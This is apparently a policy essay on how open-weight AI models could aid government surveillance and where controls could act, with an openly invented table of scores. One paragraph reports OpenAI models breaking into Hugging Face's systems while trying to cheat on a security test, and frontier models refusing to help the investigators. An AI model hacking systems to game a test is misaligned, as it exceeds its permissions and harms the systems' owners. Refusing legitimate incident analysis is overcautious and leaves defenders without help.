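The "policymaking runway" is NTIA's term for the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open model matching it. Its length matters because restrictions on open weights work best before a release. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates of six to 12 months. Both ranges describe the strongest open models, which often need far more hardware than a workstation to run.

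*How far behind are open models* calculates the gap one score at a time. If a closed model first reaches a given score in January and an open model reaches it in August, the gap for that score is seven months. This method can only count scores that open models have already reached, so it leaves out the abilities in which they are furthest behind. Averaging these gaps can also hide differences between tasks, so an assessor who wants to know the gap for linking accounts should test models on that task.

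Adoption is the hardest item to measure. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the available indicators: downloads, the number of modified versions published, and traffic through companies that host models. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63 percent of the modified models newly published there were based on Chinese models.

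These figures show which models developers like to build on, but almost nothing about which ones the police use, because an agency can download a model once and copy it to any number of computers. Download rankings also mix very different models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times the size of others. Casper and colleagues treat tracking the use of open models as an unsolved research problem. Procurement records and audits would be more informative about surveillance, despite their gaps.

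A detailed assessment could also help the agencies it is about choose models for surveillance. The assessor could reduce this risk by publishing which tasks models can now do well enough, but withholding the models' names and settings.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose an assessor studies a regional police force that owns a workstation and could afford a small server. Every figure in this table is invented. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each threshold is the lowest score that would be useful to this force.

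| Invented figures | Sorting messages by topic | Extracting names and places | Linking accounts to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency threshold | 70 | 85 | 40 |
| Best open model on the workstation | 78 | 88 | 12 |
| Best open model on the server | 82 | 91 | 31 |
| Best closed model | 84 | 94 | 52 |
| Smallest open model that is good enough | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | None |
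| Similar forces already using an open model | 40 percent | 15 percent | None |
| Does gating matter? | No | No | Yes |

Gating matters for a task when:

best unrestricted score < sufficiency threshold ≤ best restricted score

The best unrestricted score includes any closed model whose supplier allows surveillance. In this example, there is no such supplier.

The workstation is enough for sorting and extraction, so the closed model's 6-point lead would give the force better results only on tasks it can already do. Only the closed model is good enough at linking accounts, so refusing access denies the force a capability it could not otherwise have.

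That refusal matters only until an open model reaches the threshold. If the best open model that fits on the server gains 1.5 points a month, that will take six months. At the same rate, a model on the workstation would take about 19 months.

The answers depend heavily on the thresholds. For linking accounts, an intelligence agency that only wanted leads might accept a threshold of 25, and an open model on the server would be enough. A prosecutor might need 60, which no model reaches. Gating would make no difference to either of them, but for extraction it would start to matter to a user who needed 93.

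An assessor who compares each model only with the one before can miss a new ability. In the same example, suppose developers release three more open models for the server, which score 34, 37 and 40 on linking accounts. Each scores only 3 points higher than the last, but the third gives the police force an ability it did not have.

### Tracking surveillance like biological risk

AI companies could do part of this work themselves. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak proposes that they track the mass collection, analysis and de-anonymization of people's data as a risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. He considers an AI-enabled takeover of democracy no less catastrophic than those weapons. If results have to stay classified, he wants companies to at least make the testing process public.

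Barak wrote in March 2026 as if OpenAI did not yet track this risk. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from six companies' frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, suggest that those companies were not tracking it either. None of the passages mentions surveillance, and the Amazon thresholds they include concern weapons and cyberattacks. But Williams and colleagues chose the passages to illustrate marginal risk, so the frameworks may have covered surveillance elsewhere. Companies also revise these documents often, so the current versions may differ.

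A surveillance test would need a different design from a test of biological risk, because the more useful measures for surveillance are the cost per person watched and the error rate when the people sought are rare. Testers of biological risk can ask whether a model helps a novice do something they otherwise couldn't.

Tracking by companies would cover only participating developers. If their rules still allowed comparisons with competitors, a company whose model crossed a surveillance threshold could cite an open model that crossed it first. Barak's proposal would therefore help most with tasks where closed models are clearly ahead, like linking accounts in the example.

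### Who could run the assessment

No single developer can assess all the available models, because each knows its own models best and has a commercial interest in how the others look. Developers' published scores are not a reliable substitute for independent tests. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' own. But anyone with the hardware can test an open model without permission.

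Government institutes have the staff and the access to closed models, and the British one already measures the gap between open and closed models. But governments are also the main customers for surveillance, so an American institute would be assessing what other parts of its own executive branch could do. NTIA wanted the federal government to monitor these risks but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the government's later review program as secretive and voluntary, and reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models.

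Bank regulation offers another approach, because regulators watch the financial system as a whole as well as each bank. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the Basel rules, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold. It accepts that risk estimates will be imperfect, but argues that they are useful because institutions must document them, tie them to specific controls and have outsiders review them periodically. To discourage companies from manipulating the estimates, the paper proposes standard tables of risk factors and audit rights for third parties.

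An auditor with the right to inspect AI companies still could not see what a police force does with a downloaded model, so the work probably has to be divided. Universities or an independent institute could test the models, using tasks and thresholds published in advance. A body with legal access to government agencies, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, would have to find out which models those agencies have adopted. The Justice Department's inspector general had this kind of access when it counted the FBI's unreviewed recordings.

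### Open models as protection against surveillance

Limits on open models would also affect people trying to avoid surveillance. In its newsletter, the Human Rights Foundation encourages dissidents to run models on their own computers, where no company or government can see their questions. In 2026, it welcomed Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, two open models that run on a personal computer.

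Stronger models are harder to use privately. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs expensive hardware, so most activists would have to use it through a hosting company. One such company, Tinfoil, says it can't read users' prompts because the prompts stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of its hardware. HRF cautions that this is Tinfoil's own claim and that Kimi K3 can repeat Chinese censorship and propaganda.

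Openness can also help hold agencies to account. Kapoor and colleagues point out that journalists, auditors and researchers can examine an open model closely, and that companies regularly retire closed models, making earlier tests impossible to repeat. If police used an open model to flag someone's messages, a defense expert could run the same model on the same messages. A closed model might no longer be available by the time of the trial. Even with an open model, the expert would need to know which one the police had used, and agencies rarely disclose that.

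Restrictions on AI models can hinder investigators. Uren describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face asked frontier models to help analyze the attack, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. A journalist sorting through a leaked police database could face the same refusals, and would have the same reason not to send the data to an AI company.

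### Proposed rules for open weights

Proposals differ mainly in how much evidence they would require before a government restricts a model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) favors permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only with confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It accepts, however, that governments might require outside testing before release. Özcan and colleagues would put more of the burden on developers, who could open a model further only as they demonstrated its safety. The researchers found no common standard for such decisions in the European Union, the United States, China or Britain.

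By July 2026, the American and Chinese governments were both considering limits on open-weight models, mostly for reasons other than surveillance. According to Uren, US officials threatened sanctions because they believed Moonshot had copied abilities from American models by training on their answers. Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on open-weight models. Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open models, partly because companies like Hugging Face need them.

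MacCarthy also opposes a general ban but wants open models to go through the same safety reviews as closed ones. The government would ban any that failed. Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would have to enforce the ban, and cooperation with China would help cover places that American law cannot reach. MacCarthy accepts that some people would still get the banned models but argues that driving them underground would make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

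That might work against a security firm with a reputation to protect. It would do little against an intelligence agency, which can keep its own copies and doesn't need to rent a model from an American cloud company. Small models are especially hard to suppress because they are easy to copy and store. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released a much larger model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator.

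Developers could instead try to release models that lack the dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers filtered biological topics out of a model's training data and greatly reduced what it knew about them. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It is unclear whether it can remove abilities closely tied to useful ones, and surveillance analysis relies almost entirely on such abilities. A language model can be useful without knowing virology, but one that could not summarize a message or pick out a name would be of little use. Release rules designed for biological weapons are therefore likely to do much less to limit surveillance.

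### Where controls could act

NTIA recommends matching each risk with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses. Its sample grid for weapons is based on who could make one with AI's help and how easily they could get the materials. If an average person could make the weapon but the materials are heavily regulated, the suggested response is to restrict models. If only someone with a specialized doctorate could make it and the materials are sold by a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, the suggested response is to restrict the materials.

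In surveillance, personal data takes the place of the materials. Restricting it would affect both skilled and unskilled users, whichever models they had.

| Control | What it could limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Abilities that open models do not yet have | Cannot recall models already released |
| Hosting | Use of large models by people who have to rent them | Small models run on a local computer |
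| Chips | Nationwide video analysis and the largest models | A workstation is enough for much text analysis |
| Purchase of personal data | Analysis of bought location, browsing and app records | Leaves data that agencies collect themselves |
| Warrants | Searches that lack specific grounds for suspicion | Agencies may decide that they don't need one |
| Audits of agencies | Secret or inaccurate systems | Auditors need access and the power to act |
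| Encryption | Reading of private messages | Leaves contacts, locations and public posts exposed |

American limits on chip exports made it harder to train and run very large models in China, but they may also have helped to produce open models that need fewer chips. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that the limits left Chinese developers short of computing power, which gave them a reason to design more efficient models. The developers then released many of these models with open weights.

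American law on data is stricter when agencies demand records than when they buy them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's past locations. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this protection to shorter periods. But agencies say the rule does not apply to purchases. Just Security reports that several branches of the military have bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. A warrant requirement for purchases would cover this data. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, still pending in Congress, is one of the bills meant to close the gap between the rules for demanding data and those for buying it.

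A 2024 government framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data that agencies buy, but it lets each agency decide which data is sensitive and which protections to apply. One test is whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, and agencies also decide what counts as substantial. An outside auditor could at least check whether agencies apply the word consistently.

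Audits become more important as software replaces people who might object or leak. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and antiwar groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The same work might now take only a few technicians. A leak by Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, and Congress later ended the program.

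Most of these controls require a government to restrain its own agencies. In Mali, for example, the platform could produce dossiers without a warrant check, despite the country's law. But people can use encryption without the government's cooperation, and it hides the text of messages from every model, large or small. The Malian platform also flagged people who used encryption, so encryption protects people better when ordinary messaging apps turn it on for everyone and using it doesn't make anyone stand out.
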